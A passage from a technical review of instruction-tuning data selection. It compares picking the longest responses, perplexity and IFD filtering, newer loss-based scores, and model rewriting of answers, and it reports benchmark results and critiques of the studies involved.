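Shen's model trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers averaged 49.9 over seven ground-truth benchmarks, compared with 47.9 for a random 1,000, 48.1 for the examples ChatGPT scored highest and 47.4 for the untuned model. Much of the gain over random selection came from the reasoning tasks in BBH, where the model trained on long answers scored 41.3 and the one trained on random answers scored 35.2. The untuned model already scored 39.6 on BBH, so training on long answers mostly preserved an ability that training on random ones damaged.

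Zhao and colleagues found that selection by length compared less favorably on four benchmarks. The longest-answers model and AlpaGasus each gained about one point over the untuned model's 53.1, while LIMA reached 55.9. The researchers left out HellaSwag, a test of commonsense completion, because some of its questions also appear in LIMA's training data. These results make it unlikely that selection by length damages a model's knowledge, but they don't measure which model writes better emails or travel plans.

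### Results that go against the rule

Zhao's own AlpacaEval 2.0 scores show how much depends on the base model. The lengths are in characters.

| Base model | Training set | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | AlpaGasus, 1,000 | 2.69% | 745 |
| Llama-2-7B | LIMA | 2.74% | 1,360 |
| Llama-2-7B | Longest Alpaca | 3.16% | 1,810 |
| Mistral-7B | AlpaGasus, 1,000 | 4.91% | 502 |
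| Mistral-7B | LIMA | 6.76% | 1,197 |
| Mistral-7B | Longest Alpaca | 7.13% | 937 |
| Llama-2-13B | AlpaGasus, 1,000 | 4.87% | 540 |
| Llama-2-13B | LIMA | 5.64% | 1,097 |
| Llama-2-13B | Longest Alpaca | 4.80% | 1,104 |

With Llama-2-13B, LIMA wins both at equal length and in the direct comparisons. On Evol-Instruct with Llama-2-7B, the examples that GPT-3.5-Turbo scored highest reached 4.32% and the longest examples 4.09%. On MT-Bench with Mistral-7B, LIMA leads 6.18 to 5.80.

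Two results weaken the objection about judges. With Llama-2-13B, the AlpaGasus model narrowly beat the longest-answers model with answers half as long, and with Mistral-7B, the longest-answers model beat LIMA with shorter answers. A judge that scored answers only by length would have produced neither result.

Most of the gaps are tiny in both directions. The deficit on Evol-Instruct is about two of AlpacaEval's 805 questions. Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that the rule "can consistently outperform" the sophisticated methods, which is too strong for these numbers. It would be fairer to say that the rule roughly matched LIMA with almost no effort, and clearly overtook it on all three base models only after GPT-3.5-Turbo had rewritten the answers.

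Choosing the longest responses works less well when a request sets precise constraints. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, trained Llama-2-13B on the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses and measured 19.4% on the strict version of IFEval, compared with 36.2% for the full dataset. The smaller number of examples explains much of the gap, since even the best 1,000-example subset reached only 26.8%. At 5,000 examples, though, choosing the longest responses gave 22.0%, while choosing the longest *instructions* gave 27.4%.

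In the same study, one ranking reversed after a statistical adjustment for answer length. With 5,000 examples from WizardLM, choosing the longest responses scored 5.86% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 4.91% for a diversity filter adapted from DEITA. After the adjustment, the scores were 7.04% and 9.55%.

### Why long responses might help

The simplest explanation is that long responses provide more training signal, since 1,000 long responses contain many more tokens that count toward the loss than 1,000 short ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the loss fell more slowly on the longest examples than on random or short ones, which fits their view that the longest examples contain more to learn.

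Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tried to control for the amount of text. They ranked examples by four measures: total length, the ratio of response tokens to prompt tokens, the rarity of the words in the response, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. They split each ranking into three bins with equal numbers of tokens and trained a separate model on each bin. They did this for two base models (Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two datasets (FLAN and Natural Instructions, a similar collection of language tasks), for a total of 48 training runs.

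The response ratio was the most reliable guide to low perplexity on held-out examples. It also accounted for part of the apparent value of similarity. On FLAN, examples of medium similarity worked best, but that advantage disappeared when the team removed examples with high ratios. Removing examples with high similarity barely changed the results for the ratio.

Total length gave no such consistent order, but this does not contradict the rule, because Necula and colleagues count the prompt and the response together. Suppose one example quotes a 400-token restaurant review, asks whether it is favorable and has the answer "positive". Another asks for a positive review in five tokens and has a 120-token review as the answer. The first example has about 400 tokens and a response ratio of 1/400, while the second has 125 tokens and a ratio of 24. Such cases are typical in FLAN, where 85.5% of the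 examples with the highest ratios fell in the bin with the lowest total length and only 4.5% in the bin with the highest.

Zhao's and Shen's rule uses only the length of the response, so here it would select the same example as the ratio. The two can still select different examples, because a 200-token summary of a 2,000-token article is a long response with a low ratio. Necula and colleagues didn't test response length alone, so their results support Zhao's and Shen's rule only indirectly, if at all.

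Their equal bins also don't remove the effect of answer tokens. In FLAN, high-ratio examples have medians of 44 prompt tokens and 24.5 answer tokens, while the rest have medians of 113.5 and 3. Going by these medians, 1,000 tokens of high-ratio data would contain about 360 answer tokens, and 1,000 tokens of the rest about 26. The study is therefore good evidence that answer tokens matter, but it is weak support for any other benefit of long answers. It used one random seed and a 10% sample of each dataset. A judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also scored the models' answers, but its scores overlapped heavily between bins, so only the perplexity result is clear.

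Another explanation is that long responses have richer content. Yang, Nie and colleagues measured this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a language model's internal activity into a large number of possible features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognizable concept. In Alpaca, the number of active features had a correlation of 0.92 with the length of the text, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. They take this as evidence that long responses contain more to learn.

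But some correlation between length and the number of features is almost automatic, because every additional token is another chance to activate a new feature. A rambling answer would probably activate more features than a precise one, so if variety of content is what helps, length is a crude way to find it. Their own methods select for new features directly, and in the Llama-2-13B experiments on Alpaca they beat the length rule on strict IFEval at every size. With Llama-2-7B and 1,000 examples, the length rule did slightly better.

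Choosing the longest responses also changes the mix of tasks. Shen found that "write", "generate", "create" and "compose" were the main verbs in 70% of the instructions behind Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses. The rule therefore favors writing tasks, which resemble the open-ended requests in the judges' test sets, and some of its advantage may come from this match rather than from length itself. The narrower mix also hurts performance slightly. When Zhao and colleagues took the longest OpenHermes examples from each source in proportion, instead of from the whole pool, MT-Bench scores rose from 4.18 to 4.31 with Llama-2-7B and from 6.83 to 6.97 with Mistral-7B. For pools without source labels, a similar method is to group the examples into clusters and choose the longest from each.

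### Against newer selection methods

Researchers now often include the rule as a baseline, and it has performed well on Alpaca and related datasets. Jia, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively*, gave every selection method the same number of examples and training steps. Their own method chooses new data before each pass, favoring varied responses that the instruction does little to make more predictable. Fu and colleagues use a related score that counts only the most informative response tokens, and they prefer examples whose scores stay stable under small random changes. The table shows average benchmark scores when each method keeps 5% of the pool. The two studies average different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

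| Study, model and pool | Full pool | Longest | DEITA | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia, Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 47.4 | 57.8 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Jia, Llama-3-8B, Alpaca-GPT-4 | 53.6 | 60.0 | 57.4 | 62.2 |
| Jia, Llama-3-8B, WizardLM | 56.6 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 60.3 |
| Fu, Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca-GPT-4 | 42.2 | 46.8 | 45.6 | 47.7 |
| Fu, Qwen-2.5-7B, Alpaca-GPT-4 | 52.5 | 56.9 | 56.0 | 57.6 |

The newer methods score highest in every row, mostly by about a point, and the length rule always beats DEITA. All the benchmarks in Jia's averages and six of the eight in Fu's are scored against ground truth, so a judge's preferences can't explain this pattern. Fu and colleagues also found that the length rule beat every other method on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 with both base models. That conflicts with the result for Llama-2-13B trained on WizardLM data, and no study has determined whether the data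 pool or the base model causes the difference.

Fu and colleagues also trained on random subsets, and those models averaged 43.0 with Llama-3.1-8B and 49.7 with Qwen-2.5-7B. Most of the length rule's advantage over random selection comes from one benchmark, the GSM8K mathematics problems, which account for about two thirds of the gap with Llama and about nine tenths with Qwen. The Qwen model trained on the longest responses scored 84.6 on GSM8K, compared with 33.1 for the one trained on a random subset. Long answers may teach a model to write out its working before giving an answer. But the model trained on the full pool scored 77.1, even though the typical answer length was the same as in the random subset, so the random run may just have gone badly.

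Results were similar with a larger pool. Fu and colleagues chose 10,000 examples from Magpie, a filtered set of 300,000 synthetic examples, to fine-tune Qwen-2.5-7B. The model averaged 68.3 on the six ground-truth benchmarks when trained on the examples with the longest responses, and 69.2 when trained on those the new method chose.

### Reasoning traces

Since 2025, researchers have also applied the rule to reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. Developers collect traces from a strong reasoning model and train a smaller one on them. Length is more specifically a sign of difficulty in these traces, because hard problems tend to need more working.

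*s1* (2025) chose 1,000 traces for quality, difficulty and variety together, and used the 1,000 longest to test choosing for difficulty alone. Compared with the full method, choosing by length gave slightly lower scores on one benchmark (95% interval for the difference, −5.0 to −0.2 points), possibly much lower scores on another (−36.7 to 0) and no clear difference on a third (−5.1 to +10.1).

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT2REASON*, tested length more systematically on 196,000 mathematics traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the longest, middle or shortest 2%, 5% and 10%. The longest traces gave the best results at every size, and the shortest made the model worse on two of three competition tests. This may be because the short traces include sums such as 6 + 4 + 30 and cases with an empty reasoning section, while the long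 ones contain more words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often mark a model checking or changing its approach.

Training on the 10% of examples with the longest responses gave a score of 42.5% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. A random 10% gave 33.1%, the problems that a trained judge rated hardest gave 41.0%, and the full pool gave 46.5%. Combining length with difficulty gave 43.3%, and the best combination put three quarters of the weight on length.

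It isn't settled whether training on long traces makes a model reason for longer. In *Z1* (2025), which used code problems, a model trained on the longest traces did reason for longer when tested, and the team says long traces encourage more deliberate reasoning. But Yang, Lin and colleagues found that their better models gave shorter answers, while models trained on small random subsets tended to repeat themselves.

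Long traces also take more compute to train on, which comparisons by number of examples don't show. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) also report token counts in *DeGMatch*. They selected 10,000 of 93,000 mathematics traces to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. The model scored 58.7 with the longest traces and 55.0 with random ones, but the longest traces contained 142 million tokens and the random ones 60 million. Part of the gain may therefore come from training on more text, because the main comparison doesn't include a random set with as many tokens, which would hold about 24,000 traces.

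Even so, the length rule scored nearly as high as training on all 93,000 traces (58.8). It also beat two more elaborate methods, LESS (57.0) and RDS+ (58.2), even though both had examples of the target tests to work from. Lee and colleagues' own method, which removes the patterns common to most candidates' gradients before matching them to the target, scored higher still, at 60.7, and used less text (87 million tokens).

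Choosing the longest traces worked worse than random selection on code. A model trained on the 3,000 longest traces scored 16.3 on LiveCodeBench and 13.7 on CodeForces, two sets of programming problems. Training on 3,000 random traces gave scores of 19.4 and 15.5 with little more than half the tokens. Random selection also did better when Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model they tried, on mathematics traces, scoring 14.2 against 12.8 for the longest traces. Very long traces may be too hard for a small model to imitate, and in code they may record more failed attempts than useful steps, but Lee and colleagues tested neither explanation.

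## Filtering by perplexity and by loss ratios

To filter by perplexity, researchers run a language model once over the pool, without training it, and record its average loss on each response given the instruction. They then rank the examples by this loss and keep one part of the ranking, but they disagree about which part to keep. This method takes more computation than counting tokens and much less than computing gradients.

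The argument for low perplexity is that a model learns more easily from familiar text. *Task-Specificity Score* (Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh, 2026) describes this choice as implicitly favoring fluent responses to which the model already assigns high probability. Familiarity may also help explain why answers rewritten by a model make good training data. The argument for high perplexity is that surprising responses carry more information. Training on a response that the model already predicts almost perfectly barely changes its parameters.

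Keeping the middle of the ranking is meant to avoid both trivial examples and noise. According to Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay*, an example the model can already reproduce gives it little new signal, and one far beyond its ability may be mostly noise.

These arguments conflict because a high loss has several possible causes. The response may contain something the model has yet to learn, use unusual wording, or be garbled. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that a single loss figure can't distinguish these cases.

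### Comparing the loss with and without the instruction

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, tried to remove one of these causes. A poem is hard to predict whatever the request was, so a high loss on it says little about how hard the instruction is to follow. They therefore compare $L(A \mid Q)$, the ordinary training loss on a response $A$ given its instruction $Q$, with the loss when the instruction is left out:

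$$L(A) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $Q$ includes any text that the instruction refers to. Dividing the first loss by the second gives the instruction-following difficulty (IFD):

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{L(A \mid Q)}{L(A)}$$

If a response has a loss of 1.2 with the instruction and 2.0 without it, its IFD is 0.60, so the instruction lowers the loss by 40%.

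A later paper by the same group, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, divides the perplexities instead:

$$\text{IFD}_{\text{PPL}} = \frac{e^{L(A \mid Q)}}{e^{L(A)}} = e^{L(A \mid Q) - L(A)}$$

The same example now scores $e^{-0.8}$, or 0.45. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) also uses this version. All three papers call their score IFD, but values from different papers can't be compared directly.

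The two versions can also rank examples differently, because the ratio of losses depends on the proportional drop in loss, while the ratio of perplexities depends on the absolute drop. The 2023 paper gives both losses for five Alpaca examples, enough to calculate both scores.

| Response | Loss without instruction | Loss with instruction | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
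| Poem about an unseen force | 3.970 | 3.337 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Description of the coronavirus | 0.761 | 0.696 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Summary of a talk about car maintenance | 1.667 | 0.599 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.497 | 0.026 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| The single word "Frustration" | 6.593 | 0.601 | 0.09 | under 0.01 |

(The paper prints 0.928 for the poem, but its two losses give 0.84.) Li and colleagues present the poem as a good training example and the quotation as a bad one, and the ratio of losses ranks them in the same order. The ratio of perplexities ranks the quotation above the poem. The model already predicts the quotation very well without the instruction, so the instruction can lower the quotation's loss by only 0.47, although that is 95% of the total.

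Both versions equal 1 when the instruction makes no difference. Li and colleagues interpret a score just below 1 as a sign of difficulty, meaning that the model hasn't yet learned to use this kind of instruction. A score above 1 means that the instruction made the response harder to predict, which they take as a sign that the two don't match. They discard those examples and keep the highest scores below 1. A small difference can therefore decide whether an example ranks among the best in the pool, at 0.98, or is excluded, at 1.02.

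### What IFD selected from Alpaca

Li and colleagues sorted Alpaca's instructions into 100 clusters, took 10 examples from each and trained LLaMA-7B on these for one pass. They used this model to score the whole pool, then trained a final model on the top 5%, about 2,600 examples.

GPT-4 preferred this model to the original Alpaca over five test sets with about 1,000 instructions. Three people also compared answers to 100 of the instructions, with these results for the IFD model:

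| Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Alpaca | 49 | 25 | 26 |
| Random 5% | 58 | 23 | 19 |
| 5% with the highest loss | 76 | 15 | 9 |
| 5% with the lowest IFD | 87 | 8 | 5 |

The highest-loss examples lost by a wide margin, which is good evidence for dividing by the loss without the instruction. It also counts against the idea that surprising text is better, at least for Alpaca.

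The benchmark results are less impressive. The IFD model averaged 52.1 on four benchmarks, compared with 50.2 for the original Alpaca and 50.6 for the model trained on a random 5%, but it scored 36.5 on MMLU, below the original's 41.7. GPT-4 also rated it no better than the original in mathematics and coding. On WizardLM, human judges narrowly preferred the model trained on 10% of the data to the one trained on the full pool (37 wins, 32 ties and 31 losses), but its benchmark average was lower, at 51.6 against 52.8.

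The selected examples help explain this pattern. The most common requests in the top 5% of Alpaca by IFD were to write or generate a story, and those in the bottom 5% were to rewrite or edit a sentence. When a request is to correct a sentence, the prompt already contains most of the answer, so removing the prompt raises the loss a great deal. IFD therefore gives a low score to almost any task that reuses text from the prompt. The tasks it scores highest closely resemble the writing tasks behind Alpaca's longest responses.

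### Ranking data with a very small model

Scoring Alpaca with Llama-2-7B took 161 minutes. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues scored it in 8 minutes with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, less than 2% as many as Llama-2-7B. They used GPT-2 without first training it on instructions.

The IFD rankings from GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.68 on Alpaca and 0.80 on WizardLM, where 1 would mean the same order. The rankings agreed less at the top, the part that matters for selection. On Alpaca, only 28% of the examples in Llama-2-7B's top 5% were also in GPT-2's top 5%, though chance would give 5%.

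Li and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B on each selection, and GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 218 instructions with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. They report results using the same winning score as Shen, where 1 means the two models did equally well.

| Selection rule | 5% kept | 10% kept | 15% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFD from Llama-2-7B | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| IFD from GPT-2 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
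| Random | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Perplexity from GPT-2 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

GPT-2 can be used to select useful data for a much larger model, but with some loss of quality. In direct comparisons, models trained on data selected with GPT-2 lost to those trained on data selected with Llama-2-7B at all three sizes. They beat models trained on the examples that ChatGPT scored highest, though only by 1.03 at the 5% size.

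The advantage over the full pool also shrank when the pool was better. Human judges preferred the 5% model by 50 wins to 32 on Alpaca, but by only 49 to 46 on Alpaca-GPT4, a version of the dataset with answers by GPT-4.

### Length hidden in the loss

The perplexity results in that table are very poor. Li and colleagues don't say which end of the ranking they kept, but it was presumably the high end, as in their earlier experiment. Shen got scores of 0.15 to 0.21 by training on the shortest responses, so the perplexity filter may have been choosing short answers too.

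*LMD3* (2024) explains that perplexity usually falls as a text gets longer, because later tokens have more context before them. The study had to compare texts within a limited range of lengths to see any other influence on perplexity. A filter that keeps high-perplexity responses will therefore tend to keep short ones, and a filter that keeps low-perplexity responses will tend to keep long ones. There are exceptions, because an average over a few tokens can take almost any value. For example, "Frustration" has a much lower loss than the poem once the model sees the instruction.

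IFD favors long responses for a different reason. The instruction helps most at the start of a response, because after a few sentences the response itself makes the topic clear. Suppose every token has a loss of 1 with the instruction, and removing the instruction adds 3 to the loss of each of the first five tokens and nothing to the rest. A five-token response then has an IFD of 1/4, or 0.25. The instruction is just as useful for a 100-token response, but the average loss without it is only 1.15, so the IFD is 0.87.

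Li and colleagues partly recognized this, observing that a very short response has a high loss without the instruction. They consider the effect on IFD a good feature of the method. Their text says the high loss makes the score large, but this loss is the denominator, so it makes the score small, as it does for "Frustration". They didn't compare IFD with choosing the longest responses, so neither of their studies shows how much of IFD's success comes from length.

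In reasoning traces, step length matters more than the length of the whole response. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, collected 20 solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems from four large models. For each problem, they kept the five solutions to which Qwen3-4B-Base gave the highest average log-probability, and so the lowest perplexity. The selected solutions had noticeably longer steps than the rejected ones.

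The cause is the first token of each step, which is hard to predict because the reasoning could go in several directions there. If that token has a log-probability of −6 and every later token has −0.3, a ten-token step averages −0.87 and a sixty-token step averages −0.40. The longer step scores as more natural even though its other tokens are no easier to predict.

Wang, Miao and colleagues tried two corrections. One leaves the first token of each step out of the average. The other uses a regression to estimate how much the average $s$ depends on $Z$, the number of steps divided by the number of tokens, and subtracts that part:

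$$s_{\text{corrected}} = s - \gamma Z$$

The fitted $\gamma$ was −0.68, which raised the scores of solutions with many short steps. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 31.4 on the mathematics tests when trained on the uncorrected selection, 44.6 with the simple correction and 47.5 with the regression.

They also trained on the solutions with the *lowest* corrected scores. The resulting model scored 29.2% on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 31.7% for the highest corrected scores and 16.7% for the uncorrected rule. The three rules ranked in the same order on all four mathematics benchmarks and for all four models they trained. Removing the effect of step length mattered more than the choice between familiar and surprising text, at least for these traces. Some of the improvement may instead come from the mix of solutions, because the uncorrected rule took most of its solutions from one of the four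 large models and the corrected rules drew on them more evenly.

### Low, middle and high perplexity in 2026 tests

In *InstructDiff*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared all three parts of the ranking on four kinds of task. They kept 1,000 examples from each pool of 10,000, or 2,000 for code. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for mathematics and Llama-3-8B for the rest. The figures are benchmark averages. Language-model judges score the responses to general requests, and the other columns use known answers or tests.

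| Selection rule | Mathematics | General requests | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low perplexity | 27.0 | 5.7 | 49.8 | 40.3 |
| Middle perplexity | 25.7 | 4.9 | 42.4 | 41.3 |
| High perplexity | 22.8 | 5.6 | 50.5 | 39.7 |
| IFD | 22.0 | 6.5 | 44.6 | 37.1 |
| IFD from GPT-2 | 25.3 | 7.4 | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| Longest responses | 18.8 | 7.0 | 38.9 | 43.0 |
| Random | 25.8 | 3.8 | 46.8 | 40.8 |
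| Full pool | 27.1 | 4.9 | 53.1 | 43.0 |

Of the three perplexity ranges, low works best for mathematics, middle for code, and high, by a small margin, for medicine. On general requests, low and high tie, and both beat middle. No single argument about familiar or surprising text explains the results in all four columns.

Selecting data by IFD works well only on general requests, whichever model computes the scores. Like IFD, selecting the longest responses works well on general requests and badly in mathematics and medicine. We'd expect this if IFD were partly a length filter, although the results on code don't fit.

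Even the advantage on general requests may depend on the selection being small. When Su and colleagues selected 10% of a 52,000-example pool instead, selection using IFD from GPT-2 scored 6.6, while random selection scored 7.2.

Wang, Li and colleagues used larger pools, with 80,000 examples each for mathematics, code and science. They trained Marin-8B, whose developers have published the sources of all its pretraining data, so the team could choose examples from outside that data. After training on 8,000 examples, the model averaged 46.0 with random selection, 46.5 with perplexity and 44.4 with IFD. Perplexity's lead over random selection came entirely from code, where the model solved four more of the 164 HumanEval problems. Its scores in mathematics and science were slightly lower than with random selection. Each figure comes from a single training seed, so the half-point difference means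 little. The pools are also far smaller than the millions of examples some developers train on.

### Attempts to improve on a single loss

Several 2026 methods keep the idea of comparing two losses but change what they compare. Kadasi and colleagues object that IFD doesn't test whether the instruction was needed to specify the task. The same short answer might suit both "answer the question" and "summarize the passage". Their score keeps the input text $X$ and swaps the instruction $I$ for $K$ plausible alternatives $I_1, \dots, I_K$, which a language model writes without seeing the response $Y$:

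$$\text{TSS} = \log \frac{P(Y \mid I, X)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(Y \mid I_k, X)}$$

A high score means the response fits its own instruction much better than the alternatives. This fixes the problem with editing tasks, because every comparison includes the sentence to be edited. Kadasi and colleagues report better benchmark results at small budgets, with models of about a billion parameters or fewer. But a second version of their score adds a reward for low perplexity, because plain perplexity filters had proved surprisingly strong.

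Han and Huang question whether difficult examples are good teachers. They put each example into the prompt as a demonstration and measured how much it lowered the IFD of related examples. If difficult examples taught best, the two rankings should have similar tops. In fact the top tenths shared 10.1% of their examples on Alpaca-GPT4 and 14.4% on WizardLM, and chance would give 10%. Over the whole rankings the correlations were 0.39 and 0.26. (The paper's abstract calls the relationship negative, but both of these figures are positive.)

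Their selection method, which ranks examples by how much they help others, barely improved on IFD computed with GPT-2. Across two base models and two datasets, models trained on the 10% of the data selected by IFD had winning scores of 1.19 to 1.29 against models trained on the full pool, compared with 1.17 to 1.31 for the new method. Both methods beat DEITA in every case, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. On BBH, though, Llama-3.1-8B scored 35.5 when trained on IFD's selection from Alpaca-GPT4 and 40.9 when trained on either DEITA's selection or the full pool.

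Su and colleagues compare two models instead of two prompts. They train a copy of the base model on a random tenth of the pool and measure how its loss on each example changes. They discard the tenth of examples with the largest change and the tenth with the smallest, then keep those for which the model's uncertainty about the next token fell least or rose most. Models trained on the selected examples scored 31.6 in mathematics, 7.5 on general requests, 56.4 in medicine and 45.1 in code, all higher than with the full pool. Scores fell by 1.7 to 5.6 points when the extremes were not discarded. This gives some support for avoiding trivial and incomprehensible examples, but the change in loss seems to identify them better than the loss itself. The method still needs some tuning, since medicine worked better with a smaller cut at each end.

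Wang, Li and colleagues move further away from loss-based selection by comparing the model's internal activity on an answer it wrote itself with its activity on the reference answer. Differences in the early layers should mostly reflect style, so they keep examples whose late-layer differences are larger than the early ones predict. When they added noise to a pool, ranking by perplexity put the noise above all the clean examples, whereas their score rejected it. Across three domains and several selection sizes, the method's gain over the base model was nearly 1.9 times that of random selection.

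### Perplexity as a measure of the trained model

Researchers can also use perplexity to test the trained model, by measuring it on examples held out of training. Zhou and colleagues did this for LIMA with 2,000 Stack Exchange examples. Perplexity rose as training continued, which is normally a sign that a model is fitting its training examples too closely, but ChatGPT's grades for the model's answers rose too. Zhou and colleagues saw similar trends with 7- and 30-billion-parameter models and with other mixtures of data. They ignored perplexity and used 50 development requests to pick a version by hand from between the 5th and 10th passes through the training data.

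The two measures can diverge because perplexity measures how probable one particular wording is. If training lowers the probability of a reference token from 0.2 to 0.02, the loss on that token rises by 2.3, even if the model now gives an equally good word a higher probability. Repeated passes over 1,000 examples in a uniform style could easily have this effect. Some of the apparent improvement in the grades may also be in formatting, because ChatGPT's instructions reserved the top mark for answers with headings, bullet points or numbered lists.

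This result means that training on a dataset can raise a model's held-out perplexity and still improve its answers, so researchers who choose data to minimize held-out perplexity may reject good sets. It also weakens the case for response ratios in the study by Necula and colleagues, whose only clear result was lower held-out perplexity. It doesn't count against selecting data by perplexity, which uses an untuned model's loss on the training examples.

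## Having a model rewrite the responses

Researchers can have a language model rewrite the answers in a pool instead of choosing among them. The model receives an instruction with its answer and writes a new answer, which replaces the old one in training. This takes at least one model call per example, so rewriting takes fewer calls if selection has already shrunk the set. Zhao and colleagues rewrote only the 1,000 longest answers from each pool.

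### Criticizing an answer, then improving it

The rewriting prompt asks GPT-3.5-Turbo to explain why the answer isn't good, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of detail and structure. GPT-3.5-Turbo then writes a better answer "while preserving the same content". The prompt suggests adjusting the level of detail, adding bullet points or using "comprehensive words", so most of the improvements concern presentation.

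The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. For the last column, Zhao and colleagues also trained with NEFTune, which adds random noise to the numbers representing the input tokens.

| Base model and pool | Longest 1,000 | Rewritten | Rewritten, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 3.16% | 6.00% | 7.88% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 7.13% | 11.74% | 11.94% |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 4.80% | 8.44% | 8.76% |
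| Llama-2-7B, Evol-Instruct | 4.09% | 5.12% | not reported |

In the first row, the win rate rises from the equivalent of about 25 of the 805 questions to 48, and then to 63. The three models' answers average 1,810, 1,732 and 1,801 characters, so extra length can't explain the gain. Length could explain part of the gain in the next two rows, because rewriting the training data made the trained model's answers about 25% longer with Mistral-7B and 50% longer with Llama-2-13B.

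The gain on Evol-Instruct is much smaller. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo had trouble with the very long answers in that set, and the trained model's answers did become about 30% shorter. The Evol-Instruct answers also came from ChatGPT already, unlike Alpaca's, so GPT-3.5-Turbo may have had less to improve.

Rewriting the Alpaca answers made the advantage over LIMA clear. Averaged over the three base models, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the rewritten answers in 59.9% of comparisons and the LIMA model in 20.2%. Some of that margin may come from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 favoring similar answers. But the Llama-2-7B model also averaged 56.4 on the four ground-truth benchmarks, slightly above LIMA's 55.9 and about two points above the model trained on the original answers. The MT-Bench score rose only slightly, from 3.96 to 4.18.

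Zhao and colleagues' AlpacaEval comparison doesn't include a rewritten version of LIMA or AlpaGasus, so it can't show whether rewriting works better on long answers than on other answers.

### Other rewriting schemes

*Reflection-Tuning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rewrite every instruction and answer in Alpaca and WizardLM-70k. ChatGPT first criticized each instruction on points such as its ambiguity and the knowledge it required, and wrote a new instruction with an answer. It then criticized and rewrote that answer. The number of examples stayed the same, but ChatGPT could change both the request and the facts in the answer.

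On the original AlpacaEval, a Llama-2-7B model trained on the rewritten Alpaca data won 77.0% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, while the ordinary Alpaca model won 26.5%. The new model averaged 56.2 on four ground-truth benchmarks, and Alpaca averaged 50.2. These comparisons probably overstate the effect of rewriting, because the Alpaca scores appear to come from the original Stanford model, which used the first generation of LLaMA. On MMLU, the new model scored 47.6 and Alpaca 41.7, but Llama-2-7B reached 46.5 in the LESS experiments after training on random examples. The newer base model could therefore account for most of the MMLU difference.

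Rewriting also lengthened the average Alpaca answer from 66 tokens to 377, so this experiment can't separate the effect of better answers from the effect of longer ones. Zhao and colleagues report that training on the 1,000 longest unrewritten Alpaca answers gave consistently better results than training on Li, Chen and colleagues' full rewritten set.

*Selective Reflection-Tuning* (2024) tests the two stages separately. With GPT-4 as the judge, rewriting only WizardLM's instructions improved the trained model a little, and rewriting only the responses improved it more. We'd expect this if the benefit comes mainly from the text the model learns to reproduce.

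ReAlign makes more limited changes, mainly to layout. In *Reformatted Alignment*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote templates for 46 kinds of task. The template for a math puzzle, for example, calls for a short analysis, a numbered solution, an explanation, the result and a conclusion. A classifier identifies the task, and a language model such as ChatGPT checks whether the template suits the request before rewriting the answer. For five kinds of task that depend on factual knowledge, the language model also receives Google search results, so the content can change too.

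Some creative tasks, such as stories and poems, keep their original answers. Filters also restore the original if the new version is less than half as long, if only one version contains code, or if the new answer to an exam problem lacks the correct result.

With this procedure, Fan and colleagues changed about 30% of Alpaca's answers. The average length rose only from 66 to 72 tokens, but LLaMA-2-13B's MT-Bench score rose from 4.86 to 5.27. Changing just 5% of the answers gave about two thirds of the full gain in the judges' scores, which suggests that a model learns a format from relatively few examples. When the training data was No Robots, a dataset written by people, the MT-Bench score rose from 5.48 to 5.62. With Open-Platypus, a mostly human-written collection of science and logic questions, it fell from 5.94 to 5.88.

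ReAlign had a much larger effect on mathematics, where Fan and colleagues rewrote every training solution. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46.8% to 56.6%. When they trained it on competition problems from the MATH dataset instead, rewriting raised its GSM8K accuracy from 14.5% to 25.2% but its MATH accuracy only from 6.1% to 7.1%. These scores don't depend on a judge. But the rewritten GSM8K solutions were two and a half times as long as the originals, so the model trained on more text and may have learned to write out more of its working. Fan and colleagues report that step-by-step explanations without a good layout helped less, which suggests that length isn't the whole explanation.

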